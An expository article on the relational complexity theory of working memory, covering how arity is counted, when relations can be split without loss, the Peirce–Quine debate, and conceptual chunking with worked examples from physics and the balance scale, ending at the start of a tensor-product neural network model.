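# Conceptual chunking and segmentation of relations too complex for working memory

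## Relations, variables and the limit on how many people can relate at once

Conceptual chunking and segmentation are two ways people handle a relation that joins more variables than they can consider together. Both belong to a theory of mental capacity that Halford, Wilson and Phillips set out in 1998 in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*. They argued that the number of variables a person can relate in a single mental step limits human thinking, and they put that number at about four. Many ordinary concepts join more variables than that. In conceptual chunking, people recode several variables as one unit, but they cannot use the relations among those variables until they unpack it. In segmentation, people break the task into steps that are each within the limit and do them one after another.

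### Relations, instances and arity

Halford and colleagues introduce their idea of complexity with the choice of a restaurant. Suppose the money people have determines where they eat. You can write this relation as a list of pairs, each matching an amount of money with a restaurant or group of restaurants. Now suppose the importance of the occasion also matters. People choose somewhere more expensive for an important dinner, but importance may matter more when they have plenty of money than when they have little, so you can't state the effect of one factor without mentioning the other. The list must now consist of triples of money, importance and restaurant. If hunger also matters, making people extravagant except when they are really poor, the list must consist of quadruples.

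Each of these lists is a relation, a set of allowed combinations of values. One combination, such as little money, an ordinary lunch and a café, is a relational instance. A variable (Halford and colleagues also call it an "argument" or "dimension") is a slot that different values can fill, and the arity of a relation is the number of its variables. A unary relation has one variable, as in "x is big", where x can be any of various dogs. Binary, ternary and quaternary relations have two, three and four variables.

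Formally, let *S*₁, *S*₂, …, *S*ₙ be the sets of values that the *n* slots can take. Their Cartesian product *S*₁ × *S*₂ × … × *S*ₙ contains every possible combination of values, whether or not it occurs, and an *n*-ary relation is a subset of that product. For example, five amounts of money, three levels of importance and ten restaurants give 150 possible triples. If each pairing of money with importance leads to a single restaurant, the relation contains only 15 of them.

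A person can understand the sentence "John loves Mary" with one instance of loving in mind, without considering the whole relation. But to work out how the choice of restaurant would change if the diner had twice the money and the occasion mattered less, a person has to think about the variables themselves, with no particular values filled in. Halford and colleagues focus mainly on this second kind of thinking.

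Statisticians count in a way that is easy to confuse with arity. In an experiment they vary some factors and measure an outcome, and they speak of an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. An interaction of order *n* is a joint effect of *n* factors on the outcome that no smaller set of them produces. The outcome is a variable too, so an interaction of order *n* is a relation of *n* + 1 variables. In the restaurant example the chosen restaurant is the outcome:

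| Factors that settle the choice | In statistical terms | As a relation |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Effect of one factor | Binary (2 variables) |
| Money, importance | Two-way interaction | Ternary (3 variables) |
| Money, importance, hunger | Three-way interaction | Quaternary (4 variables) |

*How many variables can humans process?* (2005) tested how well people interpreted graphs of statistical interactions and found that accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. If the outcome is counted as a variable, this is an increase from four variables to five.

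### Storing items and relating them

Working memory is the small amount of information a person keeps active while thinking. Psychologists have usually measured its capacity by the number of items people can hold. Halford and colleagues think this conflates storage with processing, and they illustrate the difference with mental addition. To add 79 and 86, a person first adds 9 and 6, then has to remember the 5 and the carried 1 while moving on to the tens. Keeping those digits for later is storage. Adding 9 and 6 is processing, because the answer depends on both numbers together. The limit of about four variables that Halford and colleagues propose applies to processing.

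The figures for storage happen to be similar. In 1956 George Miller proposed that people can handle about seven chunks, which are units of any size, such as digits, letters or whole words. Later researchers lowered the estimate. When all the items are of one kind, the usual result is about three or four items or well-learned chunks, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026).

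Halford and colleagues use the storage figures as part of their case. They argue that a chunk and a variable are alike because each is a separate unit of information that may carry a little information or a lot. If someone thinks of John playing cricket at the Oval on Sunday, then John, cricket, the Oval and Sunday can be described as four chunks or as the values of four variables (player, game, place and day). So if people can process about four chunks in parallel, they should be able to process relations among about four variables. This inference is weak, because Halford and colleagues themselves insist that holding things is different from relating them. Tasks in which people have to relate the variables test the claim far more directly.

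Some later evidence supports the view that links between items are harder to keep in memory than the items themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019), people remembered lists of words and were then tested on a word picked at random from the list. They made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words that had not been in it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which word went where. The study tested memory and involved no joint decision, so it supports the emphasis on links but is not evidence for or against a limit of four.

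### Relational complexity

Halford and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by its relational complexity. This is the number of interacting variables a person must consider together in the hardest step of the least demanding strategy available to people.

The measure does not depend on the number of steps. Counting the peas in a box may take a long time, but each step is easy. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, Halford and colleagues argued that the hardest step in putting eight things in order involves only three variables. They were replying to Chalmers and McGonigle, two of the commentators on the 1998 article, who took the theory to mean that the task involves a relation of eight variables. If a person knows that A is larger than C and that A is larger than B, the order could be ABC or ACB, and learning that B is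 larger than C settles it. Someone can build a long series by repeating steps like this one.

Other tasks are hard to process one part at a time. Halford and colleagues cite the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It is grammatical and has only three nouns and three verbs, but it is very hard to follow. The reader has to decide who saw, who met, who slept, whom the man saw and whom the girl met, and cannot be sure of any of these until they have seen the whole sentence.

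The reference to strategy makes the measure realistic but harder to apply, because a task's complexity can differ between two people who do it in different ways. Another commentator, Pascual-Leone, objected that chunking and segmentation give the theory a loophole, because its defenders can always say that people who exceed the limit must have used one or the other. Halford and colleagues replied that variables which interact cannot be taken one at a time, and that researchers should establish how people do a task before counting its variables. The reply is fair as a rule of method, but it means that a count of variables is only as good as the account of the strategy behind it. Halford and colleagues accept that finding out the strategy can take a lot of work.

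### The limit and its exemptions

Halford and colleagues claim that adults can process one quaternary relation in parallel. They call this a soft limit because most of the studies they drew on gave a range of values around four. In *Computational models of relational processes in cognitive development*, Halford, Andrews and colleagues (2012) report that children can process unary relations at a median age of one year, binary relations at eighteen months to two years, ternary relations at four to five years and quaternary relations at eleven years. They add that the age for any particular concept depends on experience.

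The limit is one quaternary relation, which is much harder to process than two binary relations, although both involve four variables. If each variable can take ten values, a quaternary relation has 10⁴ = 10,000 possible quadruples, whereas two binary relations have 10 × 10 = 100 possible pairs each, or 200 in total. A relation among *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* also links six pairs of variables (*ab*, *ac*, *ad*, *bc*, *bd*, *cd*), while a relation between *a* and *b* together with another between *c* and *d* links only two. Halford and colleagues doubt that people can process two relations in parallel with complete independence, because they would have to coordinate them to avoid conflict. One way to do that is to join them into a single relation.

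The limit does not apply to vision. Halford and colleagues attribute vision to a module, a specialised process that handles a large amount of one kind of information, such as the image on the retina, and that deliberate thought cannot reprogram.

Learned association is exempt too, because Halford and colleagues apply their limit only where someone represents the relation and uses it to decide. It can be difficult to tell from behaviour alone which process is at work. In 1977 McGonigle and Chalmers trained squirrel monkeys with pairs from a series of five stimuli, rewarding the choice of A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. When the monkeys then saw B and D together, a pair they had not been trained on, they chose B 90 per cent of the time. A person might make the same choice by reasoning that B comes before C and C before D. But models of associative learning account well for similar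 results in pigeons using only strengths of preference built up over many trials, with no representation of how the stimuli relate to one another.

### Finding any missing member

A person who represents a relation can work out any one member of a relational instance from all the others. Halford and colleagues call this omni-directional access. Their 2012 article gives the example that a whale is larger than a fish. Someone who knows this can say what is larger than a fish, what a whale is larger than, and how a whale and a fish compare in size. The name of the relation counts as a member, so someone who sees 3, 2 and 5 and knows that an arithmetic operation connects them in that order can tell that it is addition.

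There may be more than one answer, since a whale is not the only thing larger than a fish. Some directions are also harder than others. Addition is a ternary relation that contains triples such as (3, 2, 5), and people who have learned their addition tables can use them to subtract, though perhaps less efficiently than they add. In the restaurant example, someone who knows how money and the importance of the occasion determine the choice of restaurant can also estimate how much money the diner had from the restaurant and the occasion.

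Omni-directional access makes it possible to say exactly what people lose through chunking and segmentation, by identifying which of these questions they can no longer answer. For example, a driver who reads 60 km/h off the dial has one number, and has to go back to distance, time and speed as three variables to say what would happen if the same journey took half as long. In their 2012 article, Halford and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to segmentation as well as to chunking.

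### Neural networks

An artificial neural network turns its input into successive lists of numbers, called activations, with one list for each layer. Each list can be treated as a point in an activation space that has as many dimensions as the list has numbers. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes networks with thousands of dimensions per layer that seem to represent millions of distinct concepts. A feature is a direction or pattern in activation space that researchers treat as one concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activation should predict the presence of the concept and that changing the activation should change what the network does. They regard the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation, and they allow that a network may have concepts that people have no natural way to describe. The input pattern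 that a feature responds to can be complicated, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls it "often highly non-linear".

The design of these networks has no counterpart to the limit of four. In a standard transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, a typical unit computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). It multiplies each number in the list *h* by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and passes the total through a non-linear function σ. A common σ turns every negative total into zero, so the effect of raising one number depends on whether the others have already brought the total above zero. If *h* has 4,000 numbers and no weight is zero, the unit computes a relation of 4,001 variables, including its own output, in one step, though a trained unit may depend appreciably on far fewer. Halford and colleagues did not mean their limit to cover such computations. In their reply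 to the commentators, they say that if an ordinary three-layered network can do a task, that is a good sign the task is basically associative.

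## When a relation can be split without losing information

People who cannot consider a whole relation at once may be able to learn it in parts. This loses no information only if the parts, when recombined, allow exactly the same combinations as the original. In their 1998 article, Halford and colleagues describe a test for this, called a reduction technique, which splits the relation into relations with fewer variables, recombines them and compares the result with the original. They define effective relational complexity as the smallest arity to which a relation can be reduced without loss, so a ternary relation that two binary relations can replace counts as binary. They add that only the methods of splitting and recombining that people can actually use should count.

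### Projecting and joining

The test uses two operations from database theory. To project a relation onto some of its variables, you delete the other columns of its table and remove any duplicate rows. To join two relations that share a variable, you combine each row of one with every row of the other that has the same value for that variable.

Halford and colleagues illustrate the test with three facts:

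- John played tennis at the school.
- John played soccer at the park.
- Mark played soccer at the park.

These facts look like a ternary relation among person, game and location. Its projection onto person and game contains (John, tennis), (John, soccer) and (Mark, soccer). Its projection onto game and location contains (tennis, school) and (soccer, park). Joining the two on game gives (John, tennis, school), (John, soccer, park) and (Mark, soccer, park). These are exactly the three original facts, so the effective complexity is binary. The split works because the game alone determines the location.

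Adding a fourth fact, that Mark played soccer at the school, leaves the projection onto person and game unchanged but adds the pair (soccer, school) to the projection onto game and location. The join now produces the false triple (John, soccer, school). Splitting on person instead produces two false triples, (John, soccer, school) and (John, tennis, park). Splitting on location also produces two, (John, soccer, school) and (Mark, tennis, school). Halford and colleagues conclude that the four facts have an effective complexity of three.

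Joining the projections of a relation recovers every original row, because the parts of each row always fit together again. The join can also add rows that were not in the original, in which case we lose the information about which combinations do not occur.

Each of these three attempts joins only two projections. A stricter test joins all three pairwise projections and keeps a triple only if all of its pairs occur. This removes (John, tennis, park), because nobody played tennis at the park, and (Mark, tennis, school), because Mark never played tennis. But (John, soccer, school) remains even though it is false, because John played soccer, someone played soccer at the school, and John played something at the school.

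No other set of binary relations would do better. Koshkin (2024), in *Logical reduction of relations*, credits the database theorist Rissanen with observing that if any set of smaller relations joins to give the original, so do the original's own projections. The four facts therefore form an irreducible ternary relation, at least if joins are the only way to recombine the parts.

More facts do not always mean more complexity. If John really had played soccer at the school, the relation would contain five facts and could be split on game without losing information.

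### Conditions for a lossless split

Database designers split large tables to avoid storing the same fact many times. They call a split lossless if joining the parts gives back the original table. The simplest lossless split uses a key, a variable whose value determines all the others. If an identity number determines a person's name, birthday and address, a designer can replace one table of four columns with three tables of two columns, each pairing the number with one other item.

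A key can also consist of several variables. Koshkin gives the example of division with remainder. Dividing 17 by 5 gives a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2, so the relation among dividend, divisor, quotient and remainder contains (17, 5, 3, 2). The dividend and the divisor together determine the other two variables, so you can split this four-variable relation into two ternary relations, one for the quotient and one for the remainder.

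A relation without a key may still split without losing information. The computer scientist Ronald Fagin proved that a split on a shared variable is lossless exactly when, for each value of that variable, the values that occur with it on one side of the split appear in every combination with those on the other side. In the sports example with four facts, soccer occurs with two people and two places, but in only three of the four possible combinations. With the fifth fact, all four occur, and the split on game is lossless.

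Some relations that fail Fagin's condition still reduce to binary relations, because joining three or more projections can recover a relation that joining two cannot. Suppose three guests, A, B and C, must have different rooms in a hotel with three rooms. There are six possible arrangements. If you split the relation on A's room, you know that neither B nor C shares with A, but B and C could still share with each other. The join contains twelve arrangements, six of them wrong. Adding the projection onto B's and C's rooms removes the six wrong ones. Koshkin notes that the relation "all different" reduces to binary relations in this way for any number of variables, although no split on shared variables achieves it.

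### Transitive inference

Halford and colleagues also apply their technique to transitive inference, as in "A is taller than B, and B is taller than C, so A is taller than C". If AB stands for "A is taller than B", four people in order of height, A, B, C and D, give four valid inferences:

| First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AB | BC | AC |
| AB | BD | AD |
| AC | CD | AD |
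| BC | CD | BD |

Halford and colleagues split this table on the second premise. CD appears in two rows, so the join combines both of its first premises with both of its conclusions, adding two false rows. One has premises AC and CD and conclusion BD, though neither premise mentions B. The other has premises BC and CD and conclusion AD. Splitting on either of the other columns also adds false rows. They conclude that transitive inference cannot, in general, be reduced to binary relations.

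That conclusion does not follow, because they joined only two projections at a time. The projection they left out in the split above pairs the first premise with the conclusion and contains AB–AC, AB–AD, AC–AD and BC–BD. The false row AC, CD, BD would need the pair AC–BD, and the false row BC, CD, AD would need the pair BC–AD, but this projection contains neither pair. Joining all three projections therefore gives back exactly the four original rows.

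This holds for a series of any length, not just one of four people. In a valid inference, the second premise starts with the person the first premise ends with. The conclusion starts with the same person as the first premise and ends with the same person as the second. Each of these requirements involves only two columns, so the three pairwise projections together contain all the information in the table.

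Elsewhere in the 1998 article, Halford and colleagues accept this kind of reduction. They call a relation decomposable if it can be written as a conjunction of relations of lower arity. In Appendix A they rebuild the ternary relation "*a* is larger than *b*, and *b* is larger than *c*" from its projections onto all three pairs. By that standard, the table for transitive inference is decomposable too. The appendix example needs only two of the pairs, since *a* > *c* follows from *a* > *b* and *b* > *c*. So if the variables are the three things compared, and not the three statements about them, splitting the relation into the pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *c*) loses no information.

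It may still be right to call the inference ternary, but for a different reason. Knowing that a relation splits into pairs does not give a person the conclusion. They have to put the pairs back together, and doing so in one step involves three variables. *Measuring relational complexity in oddity discrimination tasks*, by Phillips, who also co-wrote the 1998 article, counts complexity this way. It describes transitive inference as joining the relation "taller" to itself. "Mark is taller than Bill" and "Bill is taller than Tom" share Bill, so they join to make the triple (Mark, Bill, Tom), from which a person can read off that Mark is taller than Tom. The ternary relation is the most complex one the person has to build.

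This claim about how people reason needs behavioral evidence. Phillips cites work by Andrews and Halford in which children under five could make transitive inferences only when they could take the premises in two successive steps. Four-year-olds fell to chance when they had to integrate both premises in a single step. This result supports the ternary reading much better than the reduction technique does. But if a task's complexity is that of the most complex relation built along the way, the three original sports facts also become ternary whenever someone joins them, whereas the reduction technique classifies them as binary.

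### Choosing which facts to count

The number of variables also depends on which facts a person can use. Phillips shows this with odd-one-out tasks. Given two squares and a triangle, someone could join "the third object differs from the first" to "the first is the same as the second", which builds a ternary relation. They could instead ask which shape occurs only once, and then which object has that shape. Each question uses only a binary relation, so Phillips counts the task as binary.

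The odd one out is harder to find among a white circle, a black square and a black triangle. Each shape occurs once, so counting is no longer enough. A person first has to notice that colour is the dimension with only two values and then find the colour that occurs once. Phillips concludes that this requires a ternary relation among dimension, feature and number of occurrences. But Halford suggested to Phillips a strategy that needs only binary relations. The person picks either colour and counts the objects that have it. If there is more than one, they discard those objects, and the odd one is left. With a big white circle, a big black square, a small black square and a small black triangle, size and colour both have two values, so the number of values no longer identifies the relevant dimension. Phillips's analysis gives a quaternary relation for this set.

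Phillips regards the choice of basic facts and entities as the weakest point of the method. A face contains many relations, yet people recognise faces early in life and with little effort. Young children also seem to merge colour and size into one overall similarity, where adults see two dimensions. A researcher who has to decide what counts as one entity before counting the variables can be accused of circular reasoning.

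### Parity

For some relations, the parts carry no information about the whole. One example is the set of three-bit rows with an even number of ones: 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two columns contain all four pairs of values (00, 01, 10 and 11), so joining the pairwise projections gives all eight possible rows, four of which are not in the relation.

The same happens with any number of bits. Whatever values *n* − 1 of the bits have, you can set the remaining bit so that the number of ones is even. Every projection onto fewer than *n* variables therefore contains every combination of their values. The relation has 2ⁿ⁻¹ rows, while the join of all its smaller projections has 2ⁿ (512 and 1,024 for ten bits). No relation whose smaller projections all contain every combination can have fewer rows than parity, because each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of *n* − 1 bits needs at least one row of its own.

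Koshkin proves a general result that covers parity. If a relation excludes some combinations but none of its smaller projections excludes anything, then no join of smaller relations can reproduce it. Distance, time and velocity are an everyday example. Any positive values of two of them can occur together, but those two determine the third, so 60 km in one hour must mean 60 km/h. In Appendix A, Halford and colleagues give the similar case *x* > *yz* for positive fractions. For any two of the numbers, some third makes the statement true, so the joined projections would allow *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and *z* = 3, although 1 is not greater than 6.

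The ternary relations discussed so far compare as follows:

| Relation | Rows | Rows after the best join of two projections | Rows after joining all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sports facts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Four sports facts | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Three guests in different rooms | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Transitive inference | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Parity of three bits | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Irreducible relations also far outnumber reducible ones when the variables can take many values, as Koshkin shows by counting. If three variables have ten values each, there are 1,000 possible triples, and since a ternary relation is any set of triples, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ternary relations. A reducible one can be specified by three binary relations, each a set drawn from 100 possible pairs. That gives at most (2¹⁰⁰)³ = 2³⁰⁰ reducible relations, or no more than one in 2⁷⁰⁰. However, the count treats all relations as equally likely,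 and the relations people meet in everyday life and science are not random sets of triples. Many have keys or other regularities that make them easy to split. The argument also fails for variables with very few values, such as bits.

People can also deal with an irreducible relation without joining. For example, they can check the parity of a long row of bits by keeping a running result and updating it one bit at a time. But this adds variables that were not in the original relation, and the reduction technique does not allow for them.

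### A symbol for each event

Halford and colleagues raise an objection to their own technique that also relies on new variables. Suppose you create a symbol for each event, such as JTS for "John played tennis at the school". You can then replace the ternary relation with a binary relation between events and participants, which contains (JTS, John), (JTS, tennis), (JTS, school) and so on. You could reduce a relation of any arity to a binary one in this way.

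They reply that someone has to create the symbols first. To assign JTS to John, tennis and the school, a person has to process all three together, which is the same ternary relation. A simpler code using only pairs, such as JT for John and tennis, would fail if John had played tennis at both the school and the park. They also find it implausible that people already have suitable codes for a task they have never seen.

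The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the same device in the 1890s and called it hypostatic abstraction. His example was "*x* gives *y* to *z*". He introduced an act of giving, *t*, and said that there is some *t* in which *x* is the giver, *y* is the gift and *z* is the recipient:

*G*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = there is a *t* such that *G*₁(*t*, *x*) and *G*₂(*t*, *y*) and *G*₃(*t*, *z*)

Koshkin compares this to what database designers do when two people have the same name. They add a column of identity numbers, and the table then has a key.

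Whether the device works depends on how many symbols are available, since *d* symbols can name at most *d* events. Koshkin shows that if the variables can take infinitely many values, and the symbols are drawn from those same values, there are always enough symbols, so every relation of three or more variables reduces to binary relations. If the number of values is finite, there may not be enough symbols. For any fixed number of extra variables, almost all relations remain irreducible once the number of values is large.

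Parity of three bits shows that the symbol may need more than two values. Even parity allows four rows, which a single yes/no symbol cannot distinguish, and no number of extra yes/no variables makes binary relations sufficient. Suppose some set of binary relations among yes/no variables, including the extra ones, allows the rows 011, 101 and 110. Taking the majority value in each column, extra columns included, gives a new row. For any two columns, at least two of the three rows have the majority value in each, so at least one row has both. The binary relations therefore allow every pair of values in the new row, and so they allow the row itself. But its three original bits are 111, which has an odd number of ones.

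A single symbol with four values does work, because each value can stand for one whole row. The three-way restriction has moved into the list that matches values to rows, and somebody has to learn that list. So Halford and colleagues are right that the binary version adds a demand of its own. Their reply applies to new tasks, though. People can still use symbols they have already learned, and conceptual chunking depends on this.

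### Peirce and Quine on reduction

Logicians have disagreed about this device for more than a century. Peirce held that some triadic (three-place) relations cannot be built from relations of one and two places, and that all relations of four or more places can be built from triadic ones. Hereth and Pöschel (2011) develop a formal version of this claim in *Peircean Algebraic Logic and Peirce's Reduction Thesis*. In a lecture draft transcribed on FromThePage as *MS 464-465* (1903), Peirce also used the irreducibility of triadic relations to argue that meaning cannot be reduced to simpler ideas.

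Leopold Löwenheim in 1915 and W. V. Quine in 1954 claimed the opposite, that every relation reduces to dyadic (two-place) ones. Their method treats a triple as a pair whose first member is a pair, ((*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃). Koshkin (2024) reviews the debate in *Is Peirce's reduction thesis gerrymandered?* and sides with Peirce.

Peirce knew that giving could be broken up into three dyadic relations to an act. In 1892 he objected that this reduction doesn't formally explain how the abstract idea of the act comes from the concrete ones. His objection resembles the reply that Halford and colleagues made a century later, but it has an awkward consequence, which Koshkin takes from a 1971 article by Skidmore. Peirce himself reduced selling, which relates a seller, a buyer, a thing and a price, to two triadic relations by introducing a transaction. The seller and buyer make the transaction, and the transaction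 is a sale of that thing at that price. If inventing an act hides a three-place relation in giving, then inventing a transaction hides a four-place relation in selling, and Peirce can no longer hold the second half of his thesis, that relations with four or more places reduce to triadic ones.

By 1903 Peirce had a better answer. In the reduction of selling, the transaction appears in two relations, and linking them means only that one transaction is identical to another. In the reduction of giving, the act appears in three relations, so the act of the giver, the act that concerns the gift and the act of the recipient must all be the same act. Peirce called this three-way identity teridentity, and it is itself a triadic relation. Ordinary logical notation hides this identity by repeating the letter *t*. Koshkin argues that Quine's pairs hide it too, since the inner pair has to be linked to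 *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃.

Critics have suspected Peirce's defenders of choosing logical operations that make the thesis true. Robert Burch, who formalized it in 1991, later wrote that Peirce and Quine were both correct and that the answer depends entirely on which operations are allowed. Koshkin thinks this concedes too much, and proposes counting the three-way identities in a reduction, whatever operations it uses.

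Neither Quine's rule nor Peirce's gives Halford and colleagues the results they want. Quine's makes every relation binary. Peirce's keeps a ternary relation ternary unless one part of it combines freely with the rest. Peirce's rule would make transitive inference ternary, as they claim, but it would also make the three original sports facts ternary, which they count as binary, because the join on game uses the game in both of the smaller relations and keeps it in the result, which makes three places. Joining projections without new variables does separate the three facts from the four, but it makes transitive inference binary. Halford and colleagues' psychological condition is closer to Burch's position, because it makes the complexity of a relation depend on which operations people can carry out, and logic cannot determine that.

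## Conceptual chunking and the relations it hides

People can also bring a relation within their limit by conceptual chunking. Halford and colleagues compare it to chunking in ordinary memory, where someone who sees the letters c, a and t remembers the single word "cat". They give three principles:

1. A chunk functions as a single entity in a relation, either as one of its arguments or as the symbol that names the relation.
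2. A person cannot represent relations between items inside the same chunk.
3. A person can represent relations between the chunk and other items, or other chunks.

### Velocity, acceleration and force

Velocity, *V* = *s*/*t*, relates three variables, and a speedometer reduces them to one. A driver can easily compare a reading of 60 km/h with the speed limit or another car's speed. But the driver needs all three variables again to work out, for example, that covering twice the distance in half the time quadruples the velocity.

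Halford and colleagues say that chunking makes some relations "temporarily inaccessible". This is true of the formula for speed, which the driver can recall at any time, but not of the particular distance and time, which cannot be worked out from the speed alone. A reading of 60 km/h fits 60 km in an hour, 30 km in half an hour and any number of other journeys.

Once velocity is a single variable, it can be part of another relation, and the result can be chunked again:

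| Concept | Relation | Variables considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | *V* = *s*/*t* | 3 |
| Acceleration | *A* = (*V*₂ − *V*₁)/*t* | 4 |
| Force | *F* = *MA* (*M* is mass) | 3 |

Without chunks, the formula for force would be *F* = *M*(*s*₂/*t*₂ − *s*₁/*t*₁)/*t*, which has seven variables. Chunking means people never have to consider more than four at once. Halford and colleagues think people build up most complicated concepts this way, and that a major function of expertise is to supply the chunks.

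Each level of chunking hides more relations. Suppose a 1,000 kg car covers 10 metres in one second and then, five seconds later, 20 metres in one second. Its acceleration is (20 − 10)/5 = 2 m/s², and the force is 2,000 newtons. Someone who knows only that *F* = 1,000 × 2 can work out that a car twice as heavy would need twice the force, but not how the force would change if the car had covered those 20 metres in half a second. To work that out, they have to break acceleration down into two velocities and a time, and then break the second velocity down into a distance and a time. The second velocity becomes 40 m/s, the acceleration becomes 6 m/s² and the force triples.

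### How people acquire chunks

People need practice to form a chunk, and the same elements have to go into the same chunk every time. Halford and colleagues call this a constant mapping and treat chunking as a form of learning. *How does chunking help working memory* (Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer, 2019) cites a well-known example from Chase and Simon's 1973 study of chess players. After a brief look at a position from the middle of a real game, beginners could put about four pieces back in the right place, advanced players about eight and masters about sixteen. When the experimenters shuffled the pieces at random, the masters did no better than the beginners, because the masters had learned groups of pieces that the random positions did not contain.

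Because chunking requires practice, experimenters can prevent it by using a familiar kind of relation with unfamiliar items, such as "John is taller than Tom, Tom is taller than Peter". Participants understand height but have not already learned this particular order as a unit.

A chunk loses nothing when it merges a relation's name with a slot that has only one possible filler. Halford and colleagues give the example of a relation "mother of" that contains only the pairs (Jenny, Tom), (Jenny, Mary) and (Jenny, Jill). It can become the unary relation "Jenny is the mother of *x*", which holds for Tom, Mary and Jill. The first slot never varied, so it added no complexity. Adding a second mother to the relation would make that slot a variable.

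### Losses when two of three variables become one

Let *r*(*a*, *b*, *c*) be a ternary relation, and let *r*(*a*, [*bc*]) be the same relation after someone has chunked *b* and *c*. In the restaurant example, *a* is the restaurant, *b* is the diner's money and *c* is the importance of the occasion. A person might chunk money and importance into a budget for the evening and then think only about which restaurant suits which budget. They can no longer use:

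- **The relation between *b* and *c*.** They can't consider whether richer people tend to have more important dinners.
- **The three-way relation.** They can't consider that importance makes more difference when the diner has plenty of money.
- **Queries for *b* or *c*.** They can't estimate how much money the diner had from the restaurant and the importance of the occasion.

The third loss limits omni-directional access. After chunking, a person can still find the name of the relation, or *a*, but can find *b* and *c* only as a single chunk. For example, they can tell that someone in an expensive restaurant had a large budget, but not whether the reason was wealth or a wedding anniversary.

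Strictly speaking, the relation between *a* and *b* alone is also lost, since *b* is no longer a separate unit. Halford and colleagues qualify this slightly. They say that features of *b* and *c* can still influence the computation of *a*, and their neural network model, described below, makes it possible to see how strong that influence is.

### Labels and summary values

People can recover the contents of some chunks but not others. A label is a chunk that works as a name. Someone who remembers "FBI" can recall the three letters from long-term memory. The symbol JTS for "John played tennis at the school" is also a label, for anyone who has learned it. A summary value is a quantity computed from several variables, such as 60 km/h or a diner's budget. Many combinations of distance and time give the same velocity, so a person can't recover the distance and time from the velocity alone.

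Some chunks are values computed from their parts, yet can be turned back into those parts. Norris, Kalm and Hall (2019), in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, recount how Smith taught himself to turn every three binary digits into one octal digit, so that 101 became 5. Each octal digit stands for only one combination of three bits, so he could recover the original bits. He could remember about 12 octal digits, which allowed him to recall about 36 binary ones.

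Even a chunk that preserves all the information can hide a relation. In octal, the four three-bit rows with an even number of ones become 0, 3, 5 and 6. The digit 5 doesn't show that its row has an even number of ones. To find out, a person has to turn it back into 101 and count the ones, or have learned the list of even rows separately.

### When a summary value loses nothing

Suppose you replace *b* and *c* by a single value *g*(*b*, *c*) and still want to know, for every *a*, whether *r*(*a*, *b*, *c*) holds. You then need a binary relation *q* between *a* and the summary value, such that

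*r*(*a*, *b*, *c*) holds exactly when *q*(*a*, *g*(*b*, *c*)) holds.

Such a *q* exists if and only if any two pairs with the same summary value go with exactly the same values of *a*.

To see that this is necessary, take two pairs (*b*, *c*) and (*b*′, *c*′) with the same summary value *u*. Whether *r* holds for *a* and each pair depends only on *q*(*a*, *u*), so *r* must hold for both pairs or for neither.

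To see that the condition is sufficient, we can define *q*(*a*, *u*) to hold whenever at least one pair with the summary value *u* goes with *a*. The condition guarantees that if one of these pairs goes with *a*, they all do, so *q* is never wrong.

Which side of a balance scale goes down depends on the weight on each side and its distance from the middle. Halford and colleagues note that people can multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the two products, called moments. A weight of 3 at distance 4 has a moment of 12, and so does a weight of 2 at distance 6. Either will balance a moment of 12 on the other side and tip the scale against a moment of 10. For predicting the balance, the moment is therefore a lossless summary of weight and distance.

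Adding weight and distance instead of multiplying them fails the condition. A weight of 3 at distance 4 and a weight of 1 at distance 6 both give a sum of 7, but their moments are 12 and 6. Against a moment of 10, the first goes down and the second goes up.

A summary can hold enough information to answer one question but not another. A driver can tell from the car's velocity whether it is breaking the speed limit, but not whether it will run out of petrol, because driving 60 km in one hour and 300 km in five hours gives the same velocity.

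A lossless summary also supports inference in only one direction. If the left side of the scale has a moment of 12, the right side needs the same moment to balance it. But to find the weight needed at distance 4, a person has to break the right-hand moment into weight and distance and solve 12 = *W* × 4. Such questions matter a lot to Halford and colleagues. They discuss a neural network by McClelland that takes the two weights and two distances and computes which side goes down. It reproduces a number of findings about children, but it can't work out a missing weight, and they would not say that a child with the same limitation understood the balance scale.

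Some irreducible relations also have lossless summaries. The relation *x* > *yz* can't be rebuilt from its pairwise projections, but the product *yz* is all you need to know about *y* and *z* to compare them with *x*. This works because the product is a new variable, which the splitting test does not allow. Computing it still relates three variables, *y*, *z* and the product itself.

The amount a lossless summary saves depends on how many different values it must have. The best one gives two pairs the same value whenever they go with the same set of *a*s. If *b* and *c* are digits from 0 to 9 and *a* is their sum, there are 100 pairs but only 19 sums. The four sports facts are much less helpful. Let *a* be the place:

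| Person and game | Places |
|---|---|
| John, tennis | School |
| John, soccer | Park |
| Mark, soccer | School and park |
| Mark, tennis | None |

Each of the four pairs goes with a different set of places, so a lossless summary needs four values, in effect a separate label for each pair.

When variables have many values, chunking two of them simplifies most relations very little. Suppose each variable has ten values and a coin toss decides whether each triple belongs to the relation. Each of the 100 pairs of *b* and *c* then goes with one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of *a* values, and on average about 95 different sets occur. A chunk that preserves the relation would therefore need about 95 values to replace 100 pairs, which is almost no reduction. Velocity and moments are useful chunks because physical laws make many pairs equivalent.

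### A neural network model of chunking

Halford and colleagues also model relations in a neural network, where each additional variable requires more units. They represent the relation's name and each of its arguments by separate vectors, each a list of activations across a group of units. The network has a binding unit for every way of picking one unit from each group. To store "John loves Mary", the network sets each binding unit's activation to the product of the activations of its three units, one each from the groups for "loves", "John" and "Mary". This arrangement is called a tensor product.

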